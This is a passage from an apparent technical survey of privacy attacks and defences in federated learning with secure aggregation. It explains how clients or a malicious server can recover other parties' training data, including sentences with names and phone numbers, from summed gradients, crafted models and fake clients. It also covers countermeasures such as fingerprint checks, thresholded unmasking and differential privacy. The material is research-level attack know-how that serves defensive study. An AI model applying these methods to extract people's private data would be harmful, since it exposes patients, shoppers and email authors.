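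SecEA hides rows but doesn't reduce traffic. Tang and colleagues give formulas for its overhead but no measurements. For each entity it holds, a client sends every other client a query containing one number for each entity in the union. In the five-client version of FB15k-237, that comes to 194 million numbers for each of the other four clients, or about 3 GB per round in total at 4 bytes per number, compared with 6.8 MB for the client's own entity table.

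### What each design reveals

| Design | Who must not collude | What the server learns | What a client downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, whole union claimed | too many clients with the server, as in secure aggregation | the union; the sum and number of examples for each row | every row in the union |
| Niu and colleagues, random claims | the same | also a noisy list of each client's rows | the rows it claims |
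| Wang and Ulukus | the two databases | the union and the sum for each row | every row in the union |
| SecEmb | the two servers | the sum for each row, and so the union | its own rows and some random ones |
| SecEA | the server with any client; half or more of the clients | the union | averages for its own entities |

All of these designs except SecEA give the server an exact sum for every row, and on data like Taobao's about 87% of those sums are one client's unaltered change. Niu and colleagues' server also gets the number of training examples behind each sum, and a count of 1 shows that the change came from one client. SecEmb's server gets no such count. Withholding the sums that come from a single client would protect these clients, but the model would learn nothing in that round about most of the goods they hold.

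## What can still be learned from the sum alone?

If the clients run private set union and secure aggregation correctly, and the server sends everyone the honest model, the server learns only the union and the sum. The theorem of Bonawitz and colleagues doesn't limit what can be inferred from the sum, so it applies equally to a sum over two hospitals and a sum over 10,000 phones. Every client can also work out the sum by comparing each new model with the last.

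### What a curious client can subtract

In FedE, each hospital gets the averaged entity table back after every round. Hu and colleagues, whose server attack looked for clusters of relation vectors, also designed two attacks for a client. In the passive one, the client follows the protocol and removes its own part from the average:

$$E_{\text{others}} = \frac{N \times E_{\text{global}} - E_{\text{own}}}{N-1},$$

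where $N$ is the number of clients. Suppose the rows for asthma are (0.3, 0.3) at hospital A, (0.6, 0.9) at B and (0.6, 0.6) at C. The average is (0.5, 0.6), and A computes (0.6, 0.75), the average of B's and C's rows.

The formula applies only when every client holds the entity. If C has no asthma patients, the server averages only two rows and sends out (0.45, 0.6). A's formula then gives (0.525, 0.75) instead of B's (0.6, 0.9), and A would need to know how many clients hold the entity to correct the error.

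As in SecEA, A's own row comes back unchanged if no other hospital holds the entity, and Hu and colleagues use this to find the entities that A shares with other clients. Private set union hides from A whether any other hospital has asthma on its list, but A can learn this from the first averaged table.

A can now test a fact it suspects, such as (warfarin, treats, thrombosis). It uses its own row for "treats" in place of the others', since the clients' relation rows become more similar during training. It scores the triple twice, once with the others' entity rows and once with its own, and answers "yes" if the ratio of the two scores passes a threshold.

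In the active attack, A sends a false row for thrombosis, reversed so that the suspected triple fits badly, and waits a few rounds. If B has the triple, B's training pulls the row back until the triple fits again, so A concludes that B has it if the fit has recovered enough. B's other facts about thrombosis presumably pull on the row too, which would cause some false alarms.

These are the F1 scores on the same test of 1,000 triples that Hu and colleagues used for the server:

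| Dataset | Attack | TransE | RotatE | DistMult | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | passive | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237 | active | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| NELL-995 | passive | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| NELL-995 | active | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

An attacker who always answers "yes" scores 0.67, so 0.72 is little better than guessing. The scores again come from the best round. This matters most for the active attack, which works best in the first rounds and weakens as the model converges. Both attacks work only on entities that the attacker holds. Hospital A cannot use them on patient 17, whom only B has treated, unless the server colludes and passes on B's table.

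Hu and colleagues did not test the attacks under secure aggregation, but it should make no difference, because the attacking client uses only the averaged table and its own rows. Secure aggregation would even help the active attacker by hiding the false row from the server. FedR stops both attacks in their published form, because its clients never share entity rows.

### Recovering sentences from a sum

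In language models, the span check in DAGER fails once a gradient covers more tokens than the model's hidden dimension $d$, which soon happens when many clients' gradients are summed. Two attacks from 2026 get further by finding sentences one at a time and subtracting each one's contribution from the sum.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructs texts from one client's gradient, which mixes the gradients of a whole batch. The server collects words that fit the gradient, assembles them into many candidate sentences, and computes the gradient each would have produced. It picks the candidate that best matches the mixture, reweights all the sentences chosen so far, subtracts their gradients, and searches the remainder for the next match. On a batch of eight long film reviews with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the attack reached a ROUGE-1 score of 88.4, compared with 69.3 for DAGER. It still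 recovered some meaningful text from a batch of 128 reviews.

Li and Li recommend secure aggregation as a safeguard. However, if 16 clients each compute a gradient on one review with the same model, the average of those gradients is identical to one client's average gradient over the same 16 reviews. Secure aggregation would hide who wrote each review, but SOMP would receive the same input.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step attack in which an ordinary client that follows the protocol attacks the sum directly.

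1. The client compares the new model with the previous one to get the average gradient, and subtracts its own. This leaves the average gradient of everyone else.
2. It finds the non-zero rows of the embedding table, which show which words the others used.
3. It builds candidate sentences from these words. The model's output layer also has a row for each word, and the gradient of the row for "insulin" contains the model's internal states at the points where "insulin" came next. The client runs an unfinished sentence through the model and looks for words whose rows match the resulting state. It also favours words that make the sentence fluent.
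4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether that gradient is part of the sum.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and starts again from step 2.

Step 4 depends on singleton rows. The client compares a candidate sentence with the sum word by word, and the numbers for a word match only if no other remaining sentence contributes much to them. In practice, the words that match are those that only one sentence contains. The client accepts a sentence if at least three of its words match at the same scale, including one at the end.

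Suppose the other clients trained on "our night nurse phoned about parking today" and "the nurse phoned about insulin". The last word of a sentence doesn't count, because the model never uses it to predict anything. The longer sentence has three words of its own ("our", "night" and "parking"), so the client can confirm it. The shorter one has only "the" until the client subtracts the longer sentence. Then "nurse", "phoned" and "about" also belong to the shorter one alone, and the client can confirm it too.

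Subtraction roughly doubled the number of sentences recovered. In a test with four clients, each with 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, the client found 51 of the 128 sentences in its first pass and 49 more in seven further passes. The model was Pythia-160M, which has a hidden dimension of 768, and the sum covered up to 2,048 tokens.

Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Among their settings, only GPT-J with 16 clients and 64 sentences per client has that ratio. The attack can exceed DAGER's limit because it also uses the first feed-forward block, which is wider than $d$. The limit there depends on the number of different words, which grows more slowly than the length of the text. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, the recovered text included people's names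 and telephone numbers.

DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in any of these tests, even with few tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the new attack's advantage. DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so a sentence that is otherwise perfect counts as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to write their own version of SOMP because they had no code from its developers.

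### What the text attack requires

The attack assumes that each client sends one raw gradient, but clients usually train for several steps before they report. Shrikanth and colleagues found that recovery did not change across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates. Since step 4 of the attack tolerates only small mismatches, the model probably moved very little in these tests, and longer training with larger steps could be harder to attack. It would be unwise to rely on that, though, because SOMP scored 95.7 on GPT-2 after a client had made 20 passes over its data.

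Full fine-tuning is a more restrictive assumption. The attack needs gradients for the embedding table, the output layer and a feed-forward block, which clients that use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) normally don't send. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recovered words from LoRA updates in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, but from single clients' updates and at ranks of 512 and 1,024, far above the usual range. They then used another language model to make up plausible text around the words.

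The attack's success also depends on the model's architecture. Pythia and GPT-J run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel in each layer, so each input to the first feed-forward block depends on only one token. Most models, including GPT-2, run the two in sequence. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences over all tests, of which only 38 were correct. It accepted none from sums of 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32.

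The attack also does worse on longer texts. With 32 sentences in the sum, it recovered all of them at length limits of 16 to 48 tokens but far fewer at 96. A third of the sentences it accepted at 96 tokens were wrong, although the headline result is 100% precision.

The server can also defeat the attack by changing how it applies the sum. With FedAdam, an update rule that rescales every parameter separately, the attacking client recovered nothing. In the first round, FedAdam keeps little more than the direction of each change, which destroys the proportions that the attack relies on. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed. This defence does not protect against a curious server, which has the sum before it applies the rule.

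The experiments did not include the rounding that secure aggregation requires. Even the smallest noise tested on the gradient stopped the attack, so coarse rounding might stop it too.

### Does a larger crowd hide a client?

It is easier to check whether a known record is in the sum than to reconstruct an unknown one, because the attacker already has a candidate. A simple model shows how the size of the sum affects this kind of membership inference. Suppose each of $m$ training examples contributes a gradient of length 1 that points in a random direction among $D$ parameters. The attacker multiplies the candidate's gradient with the sum, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is about 1 if the candidate is in the sum and about 0 if it isn't, with a random error of about

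$$\sqrt{m/D}.$$

With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.1, so the two cases are ten standard errors apart. Hiding the candidate would take about as many examples as the model has parameters. Real gradients are harder to attack because they share large common components, which the attacker must first remove, as Shrikanth and colleagues do when they match words to sentences.

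In an embedding table, $D$ is only the length of one row, and $m$ is the number of examples that change that row. For a row of 18 numbers, as in the Taobao table, the error already reaches 0.47 with four examples. A little overlap between clients therefore helps a lot, but a row that only one client holds has no overlap, and only larger rounds make such rows rarer.

The formula depends on the number of examples, not the number of clients, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 43.2% of the sentences from 64 clients with eight sentences each, and 40.8% from four clients with 128 sentences each. A client's own other sentences protect a given sentence about as well as other clients' sentences do.

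Larger sums do hide more. These are the numbers of exact sentences that the attack recovered with Pythia-160M at up to 16 tokens per sentence:

| Sentences in the sum | Film reviews | Enron emails | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 | 123 | 117 |
| 512 | 42 | 48 | 76 |

The recovered share falls from 78–96% to 8–15% in the larger sum, but the attack still exposes dozens of sentences. With even larger sums, the number of exposed sentences approaches zero.

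### Comparing sums over changing groups

Secure aggregation protects each round separately, but the server can compare the sums from different rounds. For example, the three clients in the toy example, with entries of 7, 12 and 5, might take part two at a time while their entries stay the same.

| Round | Clients | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 19 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 17 |

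Each of the three sums covers two clients, so adding them counts every client twice. The result is 48, which makes the total for all three clients 24. Subtracting each round's sum from 24 reveals 5, 12 and 7, the private entries of clients 3, 2 and 1.

Lam, Wei and colleagues called this *gradient disaggregation* in 2021. Their attack also works if the server doesn't know who took part in each round. According to *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the attack reconstructs the list of participants from side information.

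Real updates change from round to round, so the server gets estimates instead of exact values. The estimates improve if the updates change slowly or if the server can combine many rounds. The list of rows a client holds changes much less than the values in them, which is why FedR's counts and Niu and colleagues' unions reveal which rows individual clients hold after a few rounds.

Ali and colleagues (2023) proposed restricting which combinations of clients can take part. One way to do this is to divide the clients into fixed batches that always take part together. If clients 1 and 2 form a batch, every sum contains both or neither, so comparing sums cannot separate them. Niu and colleagues' suggestion to always group the same clients works the same way.

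Fixed batches are hard to maintain with phones. If one member disconnects, the server has to leave out the whole batch, because comparing a sum without that member to the full batch's sum would reveal that member's contribution. If each phone has a 10% chance of dropping out, a batch of ten is complete only 35% of the time. Larger batches protect each member better but are complete less often.

The hospitals can all take part in every round, but a single absence undoes the protection. In the FedR example, the three hospitals' rows for "treats" add up to (2.1, −0.9). If C misses the next round and the other two rows have hardly moved, the sum is about (1.3, −0.8). The difference, (0.8, −0.1), is approximately C's row. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to postpone the round until C returned.

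### Training without a server

Some federations have no server. Each participant, called a node, averages its model with those of its neighbours, and secure aggregation hides the neighbours' individual models. Nodes with different neighbours receive different sums in the same round, so colluding nodes can compare sums without waiting for the groups to change.

An honest node's model is easiest to recover when a colluding node has only one honest neighbour. The colluding node subtracts its own and its fellow colluders' contributions from the sum, which leaves the honest node's model. Yu and colleagues address the harder case, in which every sum contains several honest nodes and the colluders don't know which nodes are in which sum, or with what weight.

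Suppose three colluders subtract their own contributions and are left with these numbers:

| Colluder | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| P | 19 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 3 |
| R | 12 | 1 |

In both entries, P's number is the sum of Q's and R's. If this also holds for the thousands of other entries in the update, it is no coincidence, and each honest node's weight in P's sum must equal its weights in Q's and R's sums added together. If the weights can only be 0 or 1, a node can be in P's and Q's sums or in P's and R's. The colluders conclude that one honest node holds (7, 3) and another holds (12, 1).

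Real weights are fractions, which the colluders scale up to small whole numbers. The rules that connect the sums cannot be spotted by eye, so Yu and colleagues find them with lattice reduction, a codebreaking technique that searches all whole-number combinations of given vectors for short ones. This produces a list of candidate weight patterns, which the colluders shorten using what they know about the network, such as how many neighbours each of them has.

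For each setting, Yu and colleagues generated 100 random networks and looked at parts of them that seemed solvable. They counted an attack as successful if the list contained all the true patterns.

| Nodes | Share that collude | Successful attacks | Average length of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
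| 20 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

When the list of solutions is long, the colluders may not know which one is right, although some wrong solutions still produced recognisable images of the training data. The attack also needs a very high level of collusion, with at least as many colluders as honest nodes in the part of the network it targets. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same model. In later rounds, it recovers the nodes' models but not the changes they made in that round.

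Yu and colleagues point out that colluders gain nothing from the attack if every node is connected to every other and all weights are equal, because they all receive the same sum. Similarly, a federation with an honest server produces only one sum per round. This includes the neighbour design of Bell and colleagues, in which the network determines only which clients share masks.

### What the finished table reveals

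When training ends, every client keeps the final embedding table. How much it reveals about people depends on what its rows represent. In the shop example, each customer's preference vector stays on the phone, so the finished table describes goods. In FedE, patients are entities, so each has a row.

Anyone who has the starting table can also see which rows have changed. If only the rows that clients use receive updates, the changed rows reveal the union of everything the clients held during training. Many language models use one table for both input and output, and their training changes nearly every row, so the comparison reveals much less.

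Any hospital can also use FedE's finished table to query any patient in it. Hospital A can add its own row for "diagnosed with" to the row for patient 17 and find the disease whose row is nearest to the result. That disease may be a fact from hospital B's records or a guess based on patient 17's resemblance to other patients. These models are designed to predict missing facts, so they can disclose a diagnosis that no hospital ever recorded.

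Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, measured this kind of inference for film recommendations, outside federated learning. The attacker saw only the five films that a RotatE model recommended to each user and used a second embedding model to infer the user's gender. The inferred gender was correct for 70% of users in a Yahoo dataset and 63% in MovieLens 100K, compared with 52% and 53% when the recommendations were random.

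Hayder uses 50% as the guessing rate, which may make the attack look stronger than it is. About 71% of the users in MovieLens 100K are men, so if the test group had the same mix, an attacker who always answered "male" would have done better. The gap between real and random recommendations still suggests the lists contain some information about gender.

Hayder's defence replaces some of the recommended films with random ones. With three of five replaced, the attacker's accuracy fell to 65% on the Yahoo data, and the list kept 61% of its original score. A company can do this if users see only its recommendations, but in a federation every client has the table and can compute the original list itself.

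## What can a server gain by breaking the rules?

Secure aggregation gives the server an exact sum of the clients' updates. The security proofs treat those updates as fixed inputs, but each client computes its update from a model that the server sent. A malicious server can therefore choose the model so that the sum contains only one client's update, or so that individual examples stand out in it, without breaking the cryptography.

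### Making the other updates vanish

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. The target gets the honest model and every other client gets one that cannot learn, so the other clients' updates are zero and the sum equals the target's update.

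A server can easily force the gradients of chosen layers to zero if the network uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1) gives 5 for an input of 3, and training can raise or lower that output by adjusting the 2 and the −1. If the server replaces the unit with ReLU(0x − 1), the output is 0 for every input. A tiny change to either number still gives 0, so the gradients are zero and training leaves both numbers as they are. A whole layer of such units also stops the error signal from reaching the layers before it.

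In the earlier example, Alice changed row 2 by (4, 5, 2, 9) and Bob changed it by (1, −2, 0, 3), and the server could not separate the two in the sum. If the server sends Bob a model that cannot learn, Bob sends back zeros and the server receives (4, 5, 2, 9). The attack turns every row that the target changed into a singleton row, however many clients take part. It needs no colluding client and no knowledge of anyone's data, but it exposes only one target per round.

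With an embedding table, the server also learns the target's index set. The other clients' items are still in the union, but their rows sum to zero, so the non-zero rows are the target's. This works only if the error signal must pass through the dead layer to reach the table. Pasquini and colleagues extend the technique to other kinds of network, but their experiments use image classifiers. A scoring rule such as TransE has no ReLU layer to switch off.

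The target cannot detect the attack because it receives an unaltered model, but the other clients can, since a gradient of zero everywhere practically never occurs in normal training. If they refuse to send their updates, too few clients remain to reach the protocol's threshold and the server gets nothing.

A subtler version avoids this by disabling only two parameters, about 0.0007% of the model. The server trains the target's copy so that these two parameters receive a gradient only if the client's batch contains a particular record. In every other client's copy, they always receive a zero gradient. If the summed gradient for these parameters is not zero after the round, the server concludes that the target has the record. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images. The signal appeared every time the image was in the batch, with occasional false alarms from similar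 images. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting. The server needs some similar images to train the detector. The other clients are unlikely to notice, because a well-trained model has many zero gradients anyway.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

Clients can defend against both versions by comparing models. Each client computes a fingerprint of the model it received, signs it and sends it to the others through the server, which cannot forge the signatures. A client that receives a fingerprint different from its own withdraws. The comparison adds a round of messages unless the clients can combine it with the key exchange. With only three hospitals, the clients could compare fingerprints by email instead.

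Pasquini and colleagues also suggest a version that needs no extra messages. Each pair of clients derives its mask from both their shared secret and the model. In the toy protocol, clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40. If client 2 received a different model, it might compute 73 instead. Client 1 adds 40, client 2 subtracts 73, and the leftover −33 makes the total look random.

Both checks require a trusted list of the clients' keys and assume that all clients are supposed to have the same model. Suimon and colleagues point out that the same-model assumption rules out personalised training, in which each client has its own variant, and asynchronous training, in which clients start from whichever version was current when they joined. The assumption is also awkward for large embedding tables, because a SecEmb client downloads only its own rows and so has no complete table to fingerprint.

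A server that sends the same altered model to everyone passes the check.

### Picking single examples out of the sum

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, put an extra layer at the front of an image classifier. All its units measure the same quantity, such as the average brightness of the image, but each has a different threshold. Here is an example with three clients, each training on one image of two pixels:

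| Client | Image | Brightness | Unit 1, above 0.1 | Unit 2, above 0.4 | Unit 3, above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.2 | on | off | off |
| B | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.5 | on | on | off |
| C | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.9 | on | on | on |
| Sum of images | | | (1.3, 1.9) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, 1.0) |

The gradient for a unit's weights is a sum of the images that activated it. The server subtracts unit 2's sum from unit 1's and gets (0.1, 0.3), which is A's image. It then subtracts unit 3's sum from unit 2's to get B's image. In a real model, the rest of the network multiplies each image by a factor, which the server can work out from the gradients of the thresholds. If two images fall between the same pair of thresholds, the server gets a mixture of them, so it needs more units than images to recover most of a batch.

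Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 photos almost perfectly with 128 units. As with the attacks on text, only the total number of examples matters, not the number of clients.

The server can also fish for a single image in a much larger sum. It sets two thresholds so close together that on average one image falls between them. The chance that exactly one of $n$ images does so is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

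or about 37% for large $n$. Fowl and colleagues give a more cautious rate of one image in every four batches, whatever the batch size. They recovered one photo exactly from a sum over 16,384, and it showed a car's licence plate. This version makes the model only about 1% larger.

The server needs to know roughly how brightness is distributed in the clients' images, which it can estimate from a small sample of similar images. It does not learn whose image it has recovered, unless the image itself reveals this.

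The attack works best when each client computes a single gradient. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *LOKI* that it recovered under 1% of the images when 30 or more clients each trained for eight steps. The extra layer then needs such large parameters that the clients' small changes are lost in rounding. LOKI rescales the numbers to avoid this and sends each client different image filters, which put each client's images in a different part of the sum. The server therefore also learns which client owns each image.

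In tests with 100 clients and 64 images each, LOKI recovered 77% to 83% of the 6,400 images in one round, depending on the dataset. When all clients received the same model, the recovery rate was slightly lower and the server could no longer link each image to a client.

The drawback is that LOKI adds about 80 million parameters in this test, by Zhao and colleagues' figures, even though the images are only 32 pixels wide. They note that 98% of these parameters are zero and that clients could compress them, but secure aggregation masks zeros like any other number, so each phone would have to upload about 320 MB. That takes over two and a half minutes at 2 MB per second. Models for phones usually have a few million parameters, so an addition this large would be hard to overlook.

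Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, remove the need to know anything about the data except its range. Their server sends altered models over several rounds and changes only the thresholds. If two neighbouring thresholds produce the same gradient, no example lies between them. Otherwise the server tries a new threshold in the gap, and continues until each gap contains one example. For a batch of 4,096 motion-sensor records from smartphones and a layer of 1,000 units, the share of records recovered exactly was:

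| Rounds | Recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 99% |
| 50 | 99.98% |

The attack requires the client to compute one gradient over the same full dataset in every round. Diana and colleagues did not test it under secure aggregation, but they argue that it would still recover everyone's data without revealing whose it is. That would require the same clients to take part in every round, which a few hospitals might well do but a changing group of phones would not.

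Server attacks of this kind also exist for text. According to Suimon and colleagues, a 2023 attack by Chu and colleagues alters a language model's attention layers to amplify the updates linked to chosen keywords, and can recover details such as credit card numbers.

### Checking the model itself

Clients can check that a new model follows from the previous one. A client that has last round's model and the sum of the updates can compute the next model itself, so the server has no opportunity to insert anything, though the client still has to trust the sum.

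In Rajabi and Toorani's hospital system, a separate party called a notary helps check the server's sum. Suppose three hospitals' updates are (7, 1), (12, 4) and (5, 3). The notary publishes random numbers for the round, say (3, 5). Each hospital multiplies its update by them, entry by entry, and sends the notary the total. The three totals are 26, 56 and 30, which add up to 112. If the server announces the correct sum, (24, 8), the hospitals compute 3 × 24 + 5 × 8 = 112 and accept it. If it announces (25, 8), they get 115 and know something is wrong.

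The check is reliable only if the server has to commit to a sum before it knows the random numbers. A server that knows them could announce (29, 5), which also gives 112. In Rajabi and Toorani's system the numbers are public before the hospitals upload their updates, so a malicious server seems able to search for a false sum that passes the check.

Phones that join one round a month don't have the previous model, so the server would have to prove that it computed the new one correctly. Suimon and colleagues consider such proofs too resource-intensive. Even a perfect proof would not keep the thresholds out of the model, because the server designs the first model and could include them from the start. It could also use fake clients to push the model towards the version it wants, within whatever limits the protocol sets on each update.

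Clients can also look for signs of tampering. In *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025), each client trains for five steps on 128 of its own examples before the real training starts. It tracks the average, spread and largest value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually alter, and measures how many standard deviations each new value is from the previous ones. For an untampered model, the largest deviation stayed below 4,000 throughout training. An attack that amplifies the gradient of a single example pushed it to nearly 100 billion. The check took less than a second, but on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card.

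Simpler checks can miss attacks. One existing test measures whether a single example dominates the gradient, and a score above 1 is a warning sign. Wang and Li found that the score stayed close to 0 under Fowl and colleagues' attack, because that attack recovers many examples at once and none dominates.

Wang and Li conclude that these attacks are no serious threat in practice, since the effective ones leave traces. They add that standard machine-learning software rejects or ignores parameters for a layer that the client's model doesn't have. That helps only if the model's design is built into the client's software. Fowl and colleagues had in mind services that let outside organisations supply their own models, where the extra layer would be part of the design.

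SEER, a 2024 attack by Garov and colleagues that can recover an image from a batch of 512, is the hardest attack to detect by inspection. Its server produces the altered model by ordinary training, so the parameters look natural. Wang and Li argue mainly that SEER needs batch normalisation, which modern networks have largely dropped, and that several steps of local training overwrite the changes. Their argument is reasonable against SEER but weaker against future attacks.

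Inspection has an additional problem with embedding tables. Wang and Li's detector doesn't monitor the table, and a client that downloads 100 rows out of two billion cannot examine the rest.

### Filling the round with fake clients

A server that can create fake clients can recover a real client's update without altering the model. Suppose a round has 100 clients and the server runs 99 of them. All 100 follow the protocol, and the server subtracts its own 99 updates from the correct sum to get the remaining client's update. Every client has the same unaltered model, so none of the checks above would find anything wrong.

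A minimum group size doesn't help, because the server supplies the participants. If 99 of 100 clients collude, the condition $2t > n + c$ for a malicious server requires $t = 100$, so the sum is guaranteed to include only $t - c = 1$ honest client.

Pasquini and colleagues assume a trusted registry of keys for this reason. Without one, the server could also replace real clients' keys with its own and pose as everyone's partner. Rajabi and Toorani have the server commit to the list of keys with a Merkle tree, which condenses the list into one short code. Each client can then check a key it receives against that code, so the server cannot show different keys to different clients. This doesn't prove that a key belongs to a real institution, but hospitals can check that themselves.

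Public randomness limits the server's choice of participants. In Suimon and colleagues' system, a random string that anyone can look up determines which registered users take part in each round. If half of the registered users are fake, a round of 100 contains about 50 real users, and the chance that it contains only one is negligible.

However, the draw gives little protection if most of the registered users are fake. If 99% are fake, a round of 100 contains exactly one real client 37% of the time. To reach that share, a server with 10,000 real phones would have to register 990,000 fake ones, which is easy if the operator runs the registration itself and a registration is just a key. Tying each key to a physical device would make this much harder.

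The server can also ignore some of the selected clients and claim that they dropped out. If 45 of the 100 are fake and $t$ is 51, the server needs only six real ones. Raising $t$ to 73, the lowest value that satisfies the condition with 45 colluders, increases this to 28, but the protocol then fails if more than 27 clients actually drop out.

### Withholding sums with too few contributors

The suppression attack works because the server receives a total even if only one client contributed to it. Suimon and colleagues' protocol reveals the total for a position in the update only if at least $t$ clients sent a non-zero value there. This $t$ is separate from the threshold for the whole round. Clients don't have to inspect the model, so the protocol also suits personalised and asynchronous training.

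It extends Flamingo, in which a small committee of decryptors helps to remove the masks.

1. Each client lists the positions where its update is not zero and sends the list to the server.
2. At those positions only, the client adds an extra mask for each decryptor, generated from a secret that the two share. It then masks the whole update as usual.
3. The server adds up the masked updates and forwards all the lists to the decryptors.
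4. Each decryptor counts how many clients listed each position. If there are at least $t$, it returns the sum of its extra masks for those clients. Otherwise it returns nothing for that position.
5. The server subtracts the masks it has received.

Here is an example modulo 100 with one decryptor and $t = 2$, leaving out the usual masks:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 7 + 30 | 0 |
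| Client 2 | 12 + 45 | 0 |
| Client 3 | 0 | 5 + 66 |
| Sum | 94 | 71 |
| Decryptor returns | 75 | nothing |
| Server learns | 19 | nothing |

A malicious server might add client 1 to the list for position 2. If the decryptor's mask for client 1 at that position is 18, it would then return 66 + 18 = 84. The server would compute 71 − 84 = 87 (mod 100), which is meaningless because client 1 never added that mask.

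If client 1 colludes, it can tell the server about the 18, and the server gets the 5. The decryptors therefore have to raise their threshold by the number of possible colluders. To guarantee two honest contributors when ten of 100 clients may collude, they need a threshold of 12.

Each decryptor has its own extra masks, so a single honest one can keep a position hidden. If decryptors drop out, the others help the server rebuild the missing masks from shares. A malicious server could abuse this by reporting honest decryptors as missing, so the rest refuse to help if too many are reported missing. For a committee of 40, the limit is 14.

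### What the protection costs

Suimon and colleagues simulated updates with five million entries, 40 decryptors and 256 clients. They applied the extra masks to 10% of the model, reasoning that attacks mostly target a few layers. Compared with Flamingo, this added 1.6 seconds of computing for a user who is both client and decryptor and 6 seconds for the server. Traffic rose by 21% for the user and 7% for the server. Most of the extra traffic comes from the lists and the decryptors' masks. Decryptors cannot send short seeds in place of these masks, because the server could use a seed to unmask every position.

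With 40% of the model protected, the user's computing time was 6.4 times Flamingo's. The time grows roughly linearly with the share protected, so protecting a recommender's embeddings, which make up 98% of the model, would take about 14 times Flamingo's time.

To measure accuracy, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 100 clients and set small changes to zero, leaving about 5% of the entries non-zero. When every client had examples of all ten digits, accuracy stayed within 0.01 of normal training. When each client had only two digits, it fell by up to 0.05 at thresholds of 20 and 30, because the clients' non-zero positions overlapped less.

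Embedding tables overlap far less than that. With the Taobao data, a threshold of two would leave most rows untrained, and at a threshold of 12 only the rows for the most popular goods would change.

### Which attacks it stops

Suimon and colleagues measured overhead and accuracy but did not run any attacks. Judging by its design, the protocol should stop the suppression attack, because only the target has non-zero values. It should also stop LOKI when each client gets different filters, because the clients' values are then in different positions.

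The threshold seems less effective against the attack of Fowl and colleagues, although Suimon and colleagues list that attack among those it can prevent. In the example with three images, unit 1 has three contributors and unit 2 has two. With a threshold of two, the server receives both sums and can subtract one from the other to get A's image. Only the brightest images would be safe. Setting small values to zero might disturb the subtraction, but the threshold itself wouldn't.

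The protocol even helps the attack that plants a detector in two parameters. For that attack, the server needs to know only whether the two parameters changed, and the lists show this for every client by name. Suimon and colleagues say that their protocol does not cover inferences of this kind.

### The lists are the index sets

For an embedding table, a client's list of non-zero positions is its index set. A shopper who bought items 2 and 4 would send those two positions to the server, which would forward them to 40 other users' devices. Secure aggregation over the whole table would hide them. Suimon and colleagues argue that disclosing positions poses little threat, because the known way to reconstruct data from them requires the server to send the same client an unchanged model for hundreds of rounds. That may be true for an image classifier, where a position doesn't correspond to anything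 in particular, but in a shop's embedding table each row is a product.

Combining the protocol with the designs that hide index sets doesn't solve this. In Niu and colleagues' system, clients also claim rows they don't hold. If the decryptors counted these claims, they would unmask a row with only one real holder because it would appear to have many contributors. Counting only the real holders would require the lists to reveal who they are.

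## Does added noise close the remaining gaps?

The attacks that survive secure aggregation and private set union (PSU) start from the result of the computation, which may be the sum, the union or the finished table. Differential privacy (DP) limits what an attacker can learn from that result. If two datasets differ in one protected unit, the probability of any outcome differs by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus the allowance $\delta$. This also limits how sure an attacker can become. If a rival hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain fact is in the data, then at $\varepsilon = 1$, ignoring $\delta$, it can become at most 73% sure, whatever else it knows and however it analyses the output. The privacy loss adds up over rounds of training. Ten rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ total at most 1, and tighter accounting methods give smaller totals for long training.

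### A record, a triple or a client

The unit that the noise protects matters as much as $\varepsilon$. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, protect all of a person's data. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 22 systems that combine cryptography with noise and found that only six do this, while the rest protect single records.

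A privacy guarantee for single records weakens quickly for a person who has several. If a patient appears in ten triples and $\varepsilon$ is 1 for each triple, the guarantee for the patient is only $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 22,000 depending on whether the patient's data is included.

### Each client adds a share

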